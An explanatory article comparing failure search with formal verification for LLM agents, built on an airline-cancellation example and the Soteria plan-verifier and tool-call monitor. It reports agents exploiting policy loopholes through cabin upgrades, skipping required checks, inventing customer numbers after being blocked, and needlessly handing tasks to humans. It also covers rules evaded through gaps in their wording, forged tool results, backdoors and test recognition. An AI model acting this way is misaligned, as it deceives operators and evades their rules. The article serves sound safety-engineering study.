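# Searching for the failure conditions of LLM agents before deployment, compared with proving them correct

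## What is the difference between searching for an agent's failures and proving it correct?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, change database records and write software. An agent can mistakenly cancel a booking or delete a file before anyone checks what it did, so developers want to learn how it fails before customers do. They can search for failures by running the agent in many situations and looking for a run that breaks a rule, or they can try to prove mathematically that no run could ever break that rule.

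Both approaches are much older than language models. Engineers use them on aircraft and driverless cars, and also estimate how often a system will fail in use. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, puts search, estimation and proof into a single framework.

### An airline agent

Suppose an airline lets an agent handle changes to bookings, and a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The agent has one tool that looks up a reservation, one that reports whether the whole reservation is still unflown, and one that cancels it. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only after the agent has confirmed that the passenger has taken none of the flights. The cancellation tool does not enforce this policy and will cancel a reservation whether or not it has been flown, so compliance depends on what the agent does before calling it. The case comes from τ²-bench,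 a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for comparing agents, and *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) works it out in detail.

The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and tool calls, and determines when it stops. A test result applies to the model and harness together. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with one harness per benchmark, and they caution that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results.

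Each run leaves a trajectory: the record of the agent's actions and what it observed, in order. A good trajectory here might be a lookup of RES123, a flown-status check that comes back "true, nothing flown", and then the cancellation. A specification is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. He and colleagues write the cancellation rule as a logical formula over the trajectory, which in slightly simplified notation is

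$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}.\;\exists c':\text{NoFlown}.\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id}=c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

Every call to the cancellation tool must come after a call to the flown-status tool that returned "true" for the same reservation.

A checker then decides whether the run passed. It may be a program, another model or a person, and software testers call it an oracle. A few lines of code are enough to check this formula, but not to check a requirement like "the agent explained the refund correctly". Terms vary between companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the checker a grader and one attempt at a task a trial.

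The checker needs the agent's whole trajectory, not just the final state of the database. If the agent skips the flown-status check and the booking happens to be unflown, the database still ends up correct. He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 airline tasks with the policy in its instructions and nothing to enforce it. The agent completed 24 tasks but broke a rule in seven of those 24. A checker that compared only final states would have passed all seven. Conversely, checking only the formula would pass an agent that refuses every cancellation. He and colleagues therefore count a run as a success only if it achieves the task and follows the rules.

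### Three tasks in symbols

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions that apply to agents with one change. Let *x* be a case: the customer's messages, the contents of the database, and anything else outside the agent that can vary. The survey is about cars and aircraft, and it lets only the system's surroundings vary. A language model's output can vary even when *x* is fixed, so let *r* be the random draws the model makes while writing. Then *f(x, r)* is the resulting trajectory, and *ψ* is the set of trajectories that satisfy the specification.

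Falsification is the search for one counterexample:

$$\text{find } (x,r) \text{ such that } f(x,r)\notin\psi$$

Formal verification is a proof that there is none, for every case in some set *X* and every random draw:

$$f(x,r)\in\psi \quad \text{for all } x\in X \text{ and all } r$$

Estimation needs one more ingredient, a distribution *p* that gives the likelihood of each case. The failure rate is the probability of a failing run when cases arrive according to *p*:

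$$P_{\text{fail}}=\Pr_{x\sim p,\;r}\left[f(x,r)\notin\psi\right]$$

For the airline, falsification means producing one conversation in which the agent cancels without checking. Verification means showing that no such conversation exists. Estimation means finding out in what share of next month's conversations the agent will cancel without checking. A successful proof implies a failure rate of zero under every distribution over *X*. A failure rate of zero under one distribution doesn't prove the agent correct, because the agent may still fail in cases to which that distribution assigns zero probability.

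### One failure refutes, and passes do not prove

The airline formula begins with "for every call to the cancellation tool", so a single trajectory with an unchecked cancellation disproves the claim that the agent obeys the formula, however many other trajectories comply. A thousand runs without a failure raise confidence, as Corso and colleagues point out, but the next run may still fail.

This asymmetry applies to safety properties, which state that some bad event never happens, so one recorded occurrence refutes them. A liveness property states that some good event eventually happens, such as the customer getting an answer. No finite record can refute it, because the answer might still come. In practice, a test harness stops a run after some number of steps, so the claim becomes that the event happens within that limit, which a test can refute.

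Dijkstra (1970) made the classic statement of this point in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which few they will ask for. Testing from outside can only cover a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!"

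Taken literally, the claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Dijkstra's multiplier also has finitely many inputs, but testing them all would take too long.

Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This is hard to do for an agent. Corso and colleagues observe that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such methods. Proofs about agents therefore tend to cover something smaller than the language model, such as a written plan or a program that checks each tool call.

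Proof also has limits. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes formal verification as complete over the mathematical description of the system, which is often simplified because exhaustive methods scale badly. When an automated theorem prover fails to find a proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover to prove.

### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary programs

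An agent has too many possible inputs to test them all. Dijkstra's multiplier had about 10¹⁶ cases, while a twenty-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Most of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Testers of ordinary software handle large input spaces by reading the code and picking an input for each branch, but most of an agent's decisions about what to do next are not made in branches that anyone can read. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a set of tests covers enough, and that practitioners instead make this judgment project by project.

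A tester also can't assume that an agent will treat two requests with the same meaning the same way. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five rewordings of every task. Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others, and many handled tool errors better than rephrased instructions. So passing a test worded "cancel my reservation" is only weak evidence that an agent will correctly handle "I won't be needing RES123 after all".

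An agent's behavior is also partly random, so a test may pass and then fail when nothing has changed, and the developer cannot tell at once whether the failure reflects a defect or chance. Setting the temperature (which controls random choice between words) to zero does not fully remove this randomness. Rabanser and colleagues did so where the model allowed it and ran each task five times, but outcomes still differed between runs. They attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

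Longer runs make this worse. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving issues in a software project often take more than 40 steps, and that the effect of a bad inference near the start can stay hidden until the end. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of a program's *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability *pᴺ*. By that formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 67% chance of completing 40 steps without an error. This is only a rough guide, because agents' errors are not independent and agents sometimes notice and undo their mistakes.

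Agents change the world they are tested in, and those changes cannot always be undone. After the airline agent cancels RES123, the next test starts from a different state unless someone restores the database. The world can also change during a run. The formula above requires the agent to check the flown status before cancelling, but does not limit how long before. If a customer starts a conversation in the morning, flies at noon and confirms the cancellation in the evening, an agent that checked only in the morning can satisfy the formula and still cancel a partly flown booking.

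That last case is a gap in the specification, and such gaps are common. For example, another airline rule in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that passengers may change their cabin class and that tickets above basic economy permit flight changes, so it could upgrade the customer first and then change the flight. The benchmark expected a refusal and scored this as a failure. Anthropic describes such behaviour in the model's system card, its published account of the model's tests, under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". According to a passage from the card quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, the behaviour went away once the policy stated that the intent was to block every route to a modification.

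Whether the agent failed depends on whether the airline meant what it wrote. It seems clear that proving the agent correct against the policy's literal text would not have ruled out the manoeuvre. Corso and colleagues separate verification, which shows that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what people want in use. A search can find behaviour that leads the policy's owner to rewrite it. It can also mislead when the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

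### A failure is not a failure rate

Suppose a search program holds 1,000 conversations with the airline agent, steers each one towards trouble, and gets an unchecked cancellation in 300. The program chose cases that looked likely to fail, so the 30% describes only the conversations it steered. The agent's failure rate is how often it fails on cases drawn from *p*, the requests that customers send, and it could be 3% or one in a million.

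Lee and colleagues make the same point about driving. An oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, so a determined search will nearly always find a collision. The importance of that collision depends on how likely the events leading to it are. Counting separate failures does not help much either. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The 300 bad conversations may therefore all come from one defect.

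An average rate has the opposite weakness. It can hide a failure condition, which is a feature of the input, context or task under which the agent fails, either always or with some probability. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 cancellation requests, the customer writes, without being asked, "I haven't flown any of it". Agent A skips the flown-status check in one run out of 200, whatever the customer writes. Agent B always checks unless the customer makes that claim, in which case it takes the customer's word.

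| | Expected failures, 9,950 other requests | Expected failures, 50 requests with the claim | Failure rate | Failure rate if a tenth of customers make the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 49.75 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Agent B | 0 | 50 | 0.5% | 10% |

Both agents fail in 0.5% of requests, but they carry different risks. A's failure rate stays the same when customers change their habits, while B's rises twentyfold if customers hear that the sentence speeds things up. Anyone who wants to cancel a half-used ticket can also trigger B's failure deliberately.

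Rabanser and colleagues object to single accuracy scores because they cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Their consistency measure can. It takes each task's success rate *p̂* over repeated runs and averages (2*p̂* − 1)², which is 1 for a task that always passes or always fails and 0 for one that passes half the time. Agent A scores about 0.98 and agent B scores exactly 1, even though B has the exploitable hole. Consistency is therefore useful to measure, but it has to be read alongside a list of what the agent consistently gets wrong.

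Random testing would not tell A and B apart quickly, because a sample of 100 requests has about a 39% chance of containing a failure for either one. A search that varies the customer's wording would probably find B's weakness much sooner. Rerunning the failed request would then distinguish them, since A would nearly always pass the second time and B would fail again. The developer would still not know B's failure rate, which depends on how many customers write that sentence.

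## What can be proved about an agent, and where does the proof stop?

Agent B skips the flown-status check whenever a customer claims not to have flown. A tester will find this failure only by trying a message that makes that claim. A program between the agent and the cancellation tool can prevent the failure, whatever the customer writes, by refusing every cancellation that lacks a completed check. The language model remains as unpredictable as before, but it can no longer cancel a booking without the check.

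He and colleagues built such a program into Soteria, the system their paper is named after. Before the agent acts, the model writes a plan, and a theorem prover checks the plan against the company's rules. While the agent acts, a monitor checks each tool call against the same rules and blocks any call that would break one.

### From a policy document to formulas

The airline's policy is in English, so it must first be translated into logic. In Soteria, a language model drafts the formulas from the policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding missing formulas. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the online shop in τ²-bench, and 41 for Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks with files, documents and command lines.

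Many of the formulas, like the cancellation rule, constrain the order of calls. Others constrain where a value comes from. For example, a formula can require that the amount passed to a refund tool derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which stops the agent from making up a number.

Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on what it returns. A payment tool's contract might require that the input amount be positive and that the tool return a confirmation number.

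### How the prover rejects a faulty plan

Soteria's plans are guarded transition systems, which are graphs whose nodes are stages of the procedure. Each edge carries at most one action, such as a tool call. A guard on an edge is a condition that must hold before the agent may follow that edge. He et al. give an example of a faulty plan for cancelling booking RES123. They simplify the policy to two rules: the passenger must have flown none of the flights, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old.

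```
LOOKUP        resv = Get-Resv(RES123)                then CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.created, now)    then CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                           then DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                              then NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     Cancel-Resv(RES123)                    then DONE
```

The plan looks sensible, but it never checks whether the passenger has flown. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. For each state *s*, Soteria builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes everything that could be true when the agent reaches it, given the guards the agent has passed and what the tools' contracts guarantee about their results. Dafny then has to prove three kinds of statement.

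The first is that every call respects its tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, and *P* is the precondition, this means

$$\Sigma(s)\wedge g \;\Rightarrow\; P_a(v)$$

Dafny must also show that the plan cannot get stuck. Each state has to be reachable, and at least one of its guards has to hold whatever the tools returned:

$$\Sigma(s)\;\Rightarrow\; g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n$$

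The faulty plan passes this check, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

Then come the policy rules. A rule about the order of calls needs a memory of past calls, so Soteria adds some bookkeeping that exists only inside the proof: a step counter, and a log for each tool that the rules mention. Every call to such a tool adds an entry with the step number, the inputs and the result. If *C* is the log of cancellations and *N* the log of flown-status checks, the cancellation rule becomes an assertion that must hold wherever the plan can end:

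$$\forall i<|C|\;\;\exists j<|N|:\;\; N_j.\text{step}<C_i.\text{step}\;\wedge\; N_j.\text{id}=C_i.\text{id}\;\wedge\; N_j.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

At NOT_PERMITTED the assertion holds trivially, because *C* is empty. At DONE, *C* has one entry and *N* has none, so no suitable *j* exists and Dafny reports an error. Soteria passes the name of the broken rule back to the model, which gets up to eight retries. A repaired plan must call the flown-status tool and also branch on the answer, because the tool may return "false".

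All of this happens before the agent calls any tool, and it covers every booking. A test would try specific ages, such as 12 hours and 26 hours, while Dafny treats the booking's age as an unknown number and analyzes all its possible values.

The method depends on keeping plans small. Soteria rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, and it supplies sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling, which a larger plan can call as if they were tools. With sub-plans, the median plan had 8 states instead of 11, and 65 of 68 planning attempts ended in a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

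### What the monitor adds

A verified plan does not bind the agent. In the experiments, the agent saw the plan as a shrinking list of remaining steps but could still call any tool. The monitor therefore keeps its own record of the run. When the agent proposes a cancellation, the monitor provisionally adds the call to the record and evaluates the formulas. If any formula is false, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message saying what was missing. The agent can then call the flown-status tool, get "true" and try the cancellation again. The monitor doesn't need theorem proving because the record is finite and can be searched directly.

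Soteria also has a stricter mode that permits only the calls the plan allows next. Suppose the customer asks to cancel RES123 and to see RES456. The strict mode blocks the harmless second lookup, which the ordinary mode allows.

Blocking a call works well for rules about what must come before it, but helps much less with rules about what must come after, because a monitor cannot make an agent place a call. One Toolathlon rule, for example, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria puts this obligation into the plan, uses Dafny to check that every path to success includes the read, and checks again for unmet obligations when the agent finishes. For such rules, the guarantee seems to depend partly on the agent following its plan.

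### The results

He and colleagues ran four models on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline, 114 from the shop and 43 from Toolathlon. They compared Soteria with an agent that had only the written policy, and with three existing guardrails. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against programmed rules. With Soteria, no model broke a rule in any run. The best baseline result on any benchmark was 93% of tasks without a violation.

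The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best baseline for each model and benchmark. The table shows the figures for the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested and the cheapest to run.

| Model and benchmark | Policy text only: completed | Policy text only: completed within the rules | Best baseline: completed within the rules | Soteria: completed within the rules |
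|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

The 100% score mostly shows that the monitor works, because He and colleagues scored the runs against the same formulas that the monitor enforces. They also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

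Most of the drop in violations came from the monitor, not from the proofs. When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 10 times with a verified plan, 12 times with sub-plans added, and 0 times with the monitor also on. For Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 27, 24, 22 and 0. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a plan adds to a monitor with the same formulas.

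The gain in completed tasks probably came more from the plan than from its verification. Without Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for an exchange or a return at the shop, then handed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that named the next call, it made the change every time. This is good evidence that plans help hesitant agents, but an unverified plan might have helped this one nearly as much.

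Several of the gains are also less certain than they appear in the main table. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan at every turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents using Soteria, compared with 32 cents for the agent given only the policy text. On Toolathlon, which needs one plan per task, Soteria was cheaper.

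### What the proof takes for granted

If the prover accepts the plan, the agent follows it, and every tool meets its contract, then the sequence of tool calls satisfies the formulas. An airline would also want to know several things that this doesn't establish.

The formulas may not match what the policy's writers meant. In one run without guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini faced a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent upgraded the booking to business class, which is cancellable, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria's monitor would have stopped that run, but only because the agent had also failed to check whether any of the flights had been flown. The formulas that He and colleagues list allow cabin changes, and they allow a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed a business-class booking. An agent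 that upgrades the booking, looks it up again, confirms that nobody has flown and then cancels appears to satisfy all 24 formulas.

The same list has smaller gaps. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened to the flight, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay. A Toolathlon rule against destructive deletion checks for four strings, including "rm -rf", but the equivalent command "rm -r -f" contains none of them. A prover cannot detect these gaps because it compares the plan only with the formulas.

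The proof also assumes that the tools satisfy their contracts. Soteria checks each result against the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if, for example, a cancellation returns a booking that is still active. It can't detect when a flown-status tool returns "true" for a passenger who hasn't flown, because "true" is a valid answer.

The formulas cover only tool calls, not what the agent tells the customer. An agent can follow every rule and still quote the wrong refund. It can also misunderstand which of two bookings the customer wants to cancel, look up the wrong one, check it properly and cancel it.

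### Rules about information

Rules can also cover some of what an agent writes, if they track where the data goes. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as intended.

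To foresee such cases, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use in aviation. The developer lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The developer then works out which behaviour could cause each loss and writes a requirement to prevent it. For the calendar, this yields two precise rules. The first makes event details, and anything derived from them, private to the attendees, and forbids any email from containing data that is private from its recipient. The second requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

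Doshi and colleagues tested these rules on a model of the agent written in Alloy, a language whose analyser tries every possible run up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a run that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once they were enforced. Useful runs were still possible under the rules. The result covers runs up to that length in a model of the tools. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's calls.

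The approach requires every piece of data to carry a label such as "private" or "public", and Doshi and colleagues want tool providers to supply the labels. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but it cannot trust those on tools its agent picks up from an open market. Language models make labelling even harder because anything the agent has read may influence what it writes next. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that forbids any email once the agent has listed the calendar. That policy would stop the agent from moving any meeting after looking at the calendar, because every change requires an email.

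### How well do models translate rules?

People checked Soteria's formulas by hand, and the wider literature suggests they were right to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agents' behaviour, and identified translation from ordinary language as the main bottleneck.

The review's best-known figure comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a described task into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced well-formed PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the reference answer. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. For translation into temporal logic, a language for rules about order and time, the review reports that 44.4% to 86.1% of translations were correct, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities.

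Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so I would not expect these percentages to hold today.

The type of error matters more than its frequency. A badly formed rule produces an error message, but the prover accepts a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing, and the developer receives a proof of a property they didn't intend.

### When blocking leaves the task undone

Enforcing a correct rule can stop an agent from completing most of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. A guardrail intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guardrail blocked an agent that had not authenticated the customer, the agent made up a customer number, was blocked again, and made up another. The study's name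 for the lost tasks is the "verifier tax".

Dantas and colleagues suggest that, because models rarely see blocked tool calls in training, a block puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to err, and each error makes the situation less familiar. No study they reviewed has tested this mechanism. A standard result in imitation learning is that when errors compound in this way, a learner with error rate ε per step can make on the order of *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps, instead of *T*ε.

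The review rates the evidence for both findings as "Very Low", the bottom grade of a scale borrowed from medicine, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of the review's nine main claims get this grade. Each of the two findings comes from a single benchmark or study, and no one has replicated the 94% and 5% figures. One person did the review's original screening, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that the screening had missed.

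Soteria's results are partial evidence against the verifier tax, because its monitor blocks calls and its agents still finish more tasks. The tax does appear in the same experiments when agents had no plan to fall back on. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 46.5% within the rules when it had only the policy text, and between 29.8% and 38.6% with the three other guardrails. On the airline tasks, though, all three guardrails helped GPT-5.4-mini. The tax also remains with Soteria on Toolathlon, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria, although most of the unguarded completions had broken a rule.

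Another system in the review, Agent-C, avoids the dead end differently, by constraining the model while it writes a tool call so that it produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one refused. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The loss in task completion from a guardrail seems to depend heavily on what the agent is given to do after a refusal, and not just on how much the guardrail refuses.

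### Proofs about the world

Soteria's guarantee ends at the tool call. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for guarantees that extend to an AI system's effects on the world. In its programme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Soteria's tool contracts are a very small world model in this sense. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

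Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A model could also contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Any estimate from tests depends on the system meeting similar conditions in use, and this fails if the world changes or if the system can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

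Zac Hatfield-Dodds disputes much of this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests Python programs by randomised search. He likes formal methods but thinks their advocates promise too much. Like Corso and colleagues, he considers language models too large to verify from their weights. He thinks using a world model replaces this problem with another, because someone must then show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong.

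Hatfield-Dodds uses the example of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that come with safety proofs. He thinks this requires proving that a given sequence is safe for humans, which he estimates would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving that a machine refuses a fixed list of known pathogens would require far less biology, but the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

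Even a good world model needs accurate data about the current state of what it describes, and nobody has such data for a human body or a society. A proof also applies only to one particular system, and a customer who talks to an agent over the internet cannot directly confirm that the company is running that system.

The best reply is that engineers can design systems so that the important properties are provable, and leave out the parts that would defeat a proof, rather than try to verify whatever systems they already have. They don't have to trust the designer either, because an untrusted AI can deliver a program with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted checker can confirm the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and AI systems have become very good at finding them, so this approach is getting easier.

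That reply is convincing for passwords, cryptographic keys and tool calls, where people can write down exactly what must not happen, but much weaker for harm in general. An airline can prove that its agent never cancels a booking without checking its flown status, but it would need a model of every traveller's circumstances to prove that no cancellation ever strands a traveller. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply that model. Hatfield-Dodds himself wants formal verification to be one part of a portfolio, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can contribute to a guarantee, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much can eventually be proved.

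### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have tested verified programs, which gives some evidence of how well proofs hold up in ordinary software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in the language C to test compilers, which translate such programs into machine code. Csmith ensures that each program has only one correct result, so the researchers could compile it with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare their results. If one version's result differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version was probably wrong.

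In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 incorrectly, so that 1 came out as the larger number.

Csmith was also used to test CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. It found bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all of them in parts that the proof did not cover. The Csmith paper, as quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), reports that about six years of processor time spent testing the development version of early 2011 revealed no wrong code, and that CompCert was the only compiler tested with this result.

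Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested it with disrupted networks and file systems, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of looking, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

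Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the systems ran in. The server of one system, Verdi, assumed that a single network read would return a whole request, and crashed when only part of one arrived. A client could also make the server give wrong answers by hiding a second command inside a request. IronFleet's developers verified it with Dafny, but two bugs in its verification framework could let incorrect programs pass.

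These studies are old and cover one compiler and three prototypes, but they suggest where to look for failures in an agent that has been partly proved correct. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a test kit that checks the connections between the verified code and everything else, rather than the verified code itself, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In Soteria, the equivalent parts to test are the formulas, the tool contracts and the code that passes calls between the model and the tools. The proof doesn't cover the agent's choices within the rules or anything it says to the customer, so these need as much testing as before.

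## How are the inputs and tasks that make an agent fail found?

The developer has to run the agent to find failures that a proof does not rule out. Every search method repeatedly chooses a test, runs the agent on it, and scores the trajectory. Methods differ in what they vary between tests, such as the customer's words or the contents of the agent's memory, and in how much the last result influences the choice of the next test.

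### Random sampling

The simplest method is to sample conversations at random, without using the scores. The tester draws them from past requests or has a simulated user (a language model that plays the customer) write them. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the first failure takes 1/*p* runs on average.

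Agent B, which skips the flown-status check whenever a customer claims not to have flown, fails in 0.5% of requests, so finding its first failure takes about 200 runs on average. Most companies can afford that. Finding a failure that happens once in a million requests takes a million runs on average, which would cost about $320,000 at the 32 cents per airline task that He and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

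Random sampling finds failures as often as they occur in the distribution it draws from, so a tester can estimate the failure rate from the count. More sophisticated methods lose this advantage. Random sampling is also the natural baseline for guided search, which is only worth its complexity if it finds more failures in the same number of runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for systems that fail too rarely for random sampling. They tried it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The tester controls the system's surroundings, here the simulated pilots' manoeuvres, and ACAS X responds.

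The method treats testing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the tester observes a state *s*, chooses a disturbance *x* and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and that choice. Reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, then looks for the disturbances that bring the highest total reward. The reward is

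$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

*p(x | s)* is the probability of that disturbance in real use, *R_E* is a fixed reward for reaching a failure, and *d* is a penalty for missing it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so of the runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most likely.

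A hypothetical airline agent has agent B's weakness and also accepts a forged tool result that the customer pastes into the chat. The table gives made-up probabilities for the customer's two messages in three conversations, with *R_E* set to 0.

| Conversation | Probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Unchecked cancellation? | Total if *d* = 100 | Total if *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to have flown, then confirms | 0.005 × 0.9 | −5.40 | Yes | −5.40 | −5.40 |
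| Says a colleague has checked, then pastes a forged result | 0.001 × 0.002 | −13.12 | Yes | −13.12 | −13.12 |
| Asks plainly, then confirms | 0.98 × 0.9 | −0.13 | No | −100.13 | −3.13 |

With a penalty of 100, the claim gets the highest reward, ranking above the forgery because it is 2,250 times as likely. With a penalty of 3, the harmless conversation gets a higher reward than either failure, so the search would settle on customers who cause no trouble. The penalty must therefore be large enough that any failure the tester wants to find, however unlikely, gets a higher reward than a harmless conversation.

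The penalty can also guide the search. For aircraft, *d* is the distance between them at their closest point, which distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing happened. There is no similar measurement of how close an agent came to cancelling without checking. A tester could ask a model to judge this, but the search would then depend on the accuracy of that judgment.

To choose disturbances, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search. The program stores the disturbances it has tried as a branching tree, and at each branch it follows the option with the highest value of

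$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

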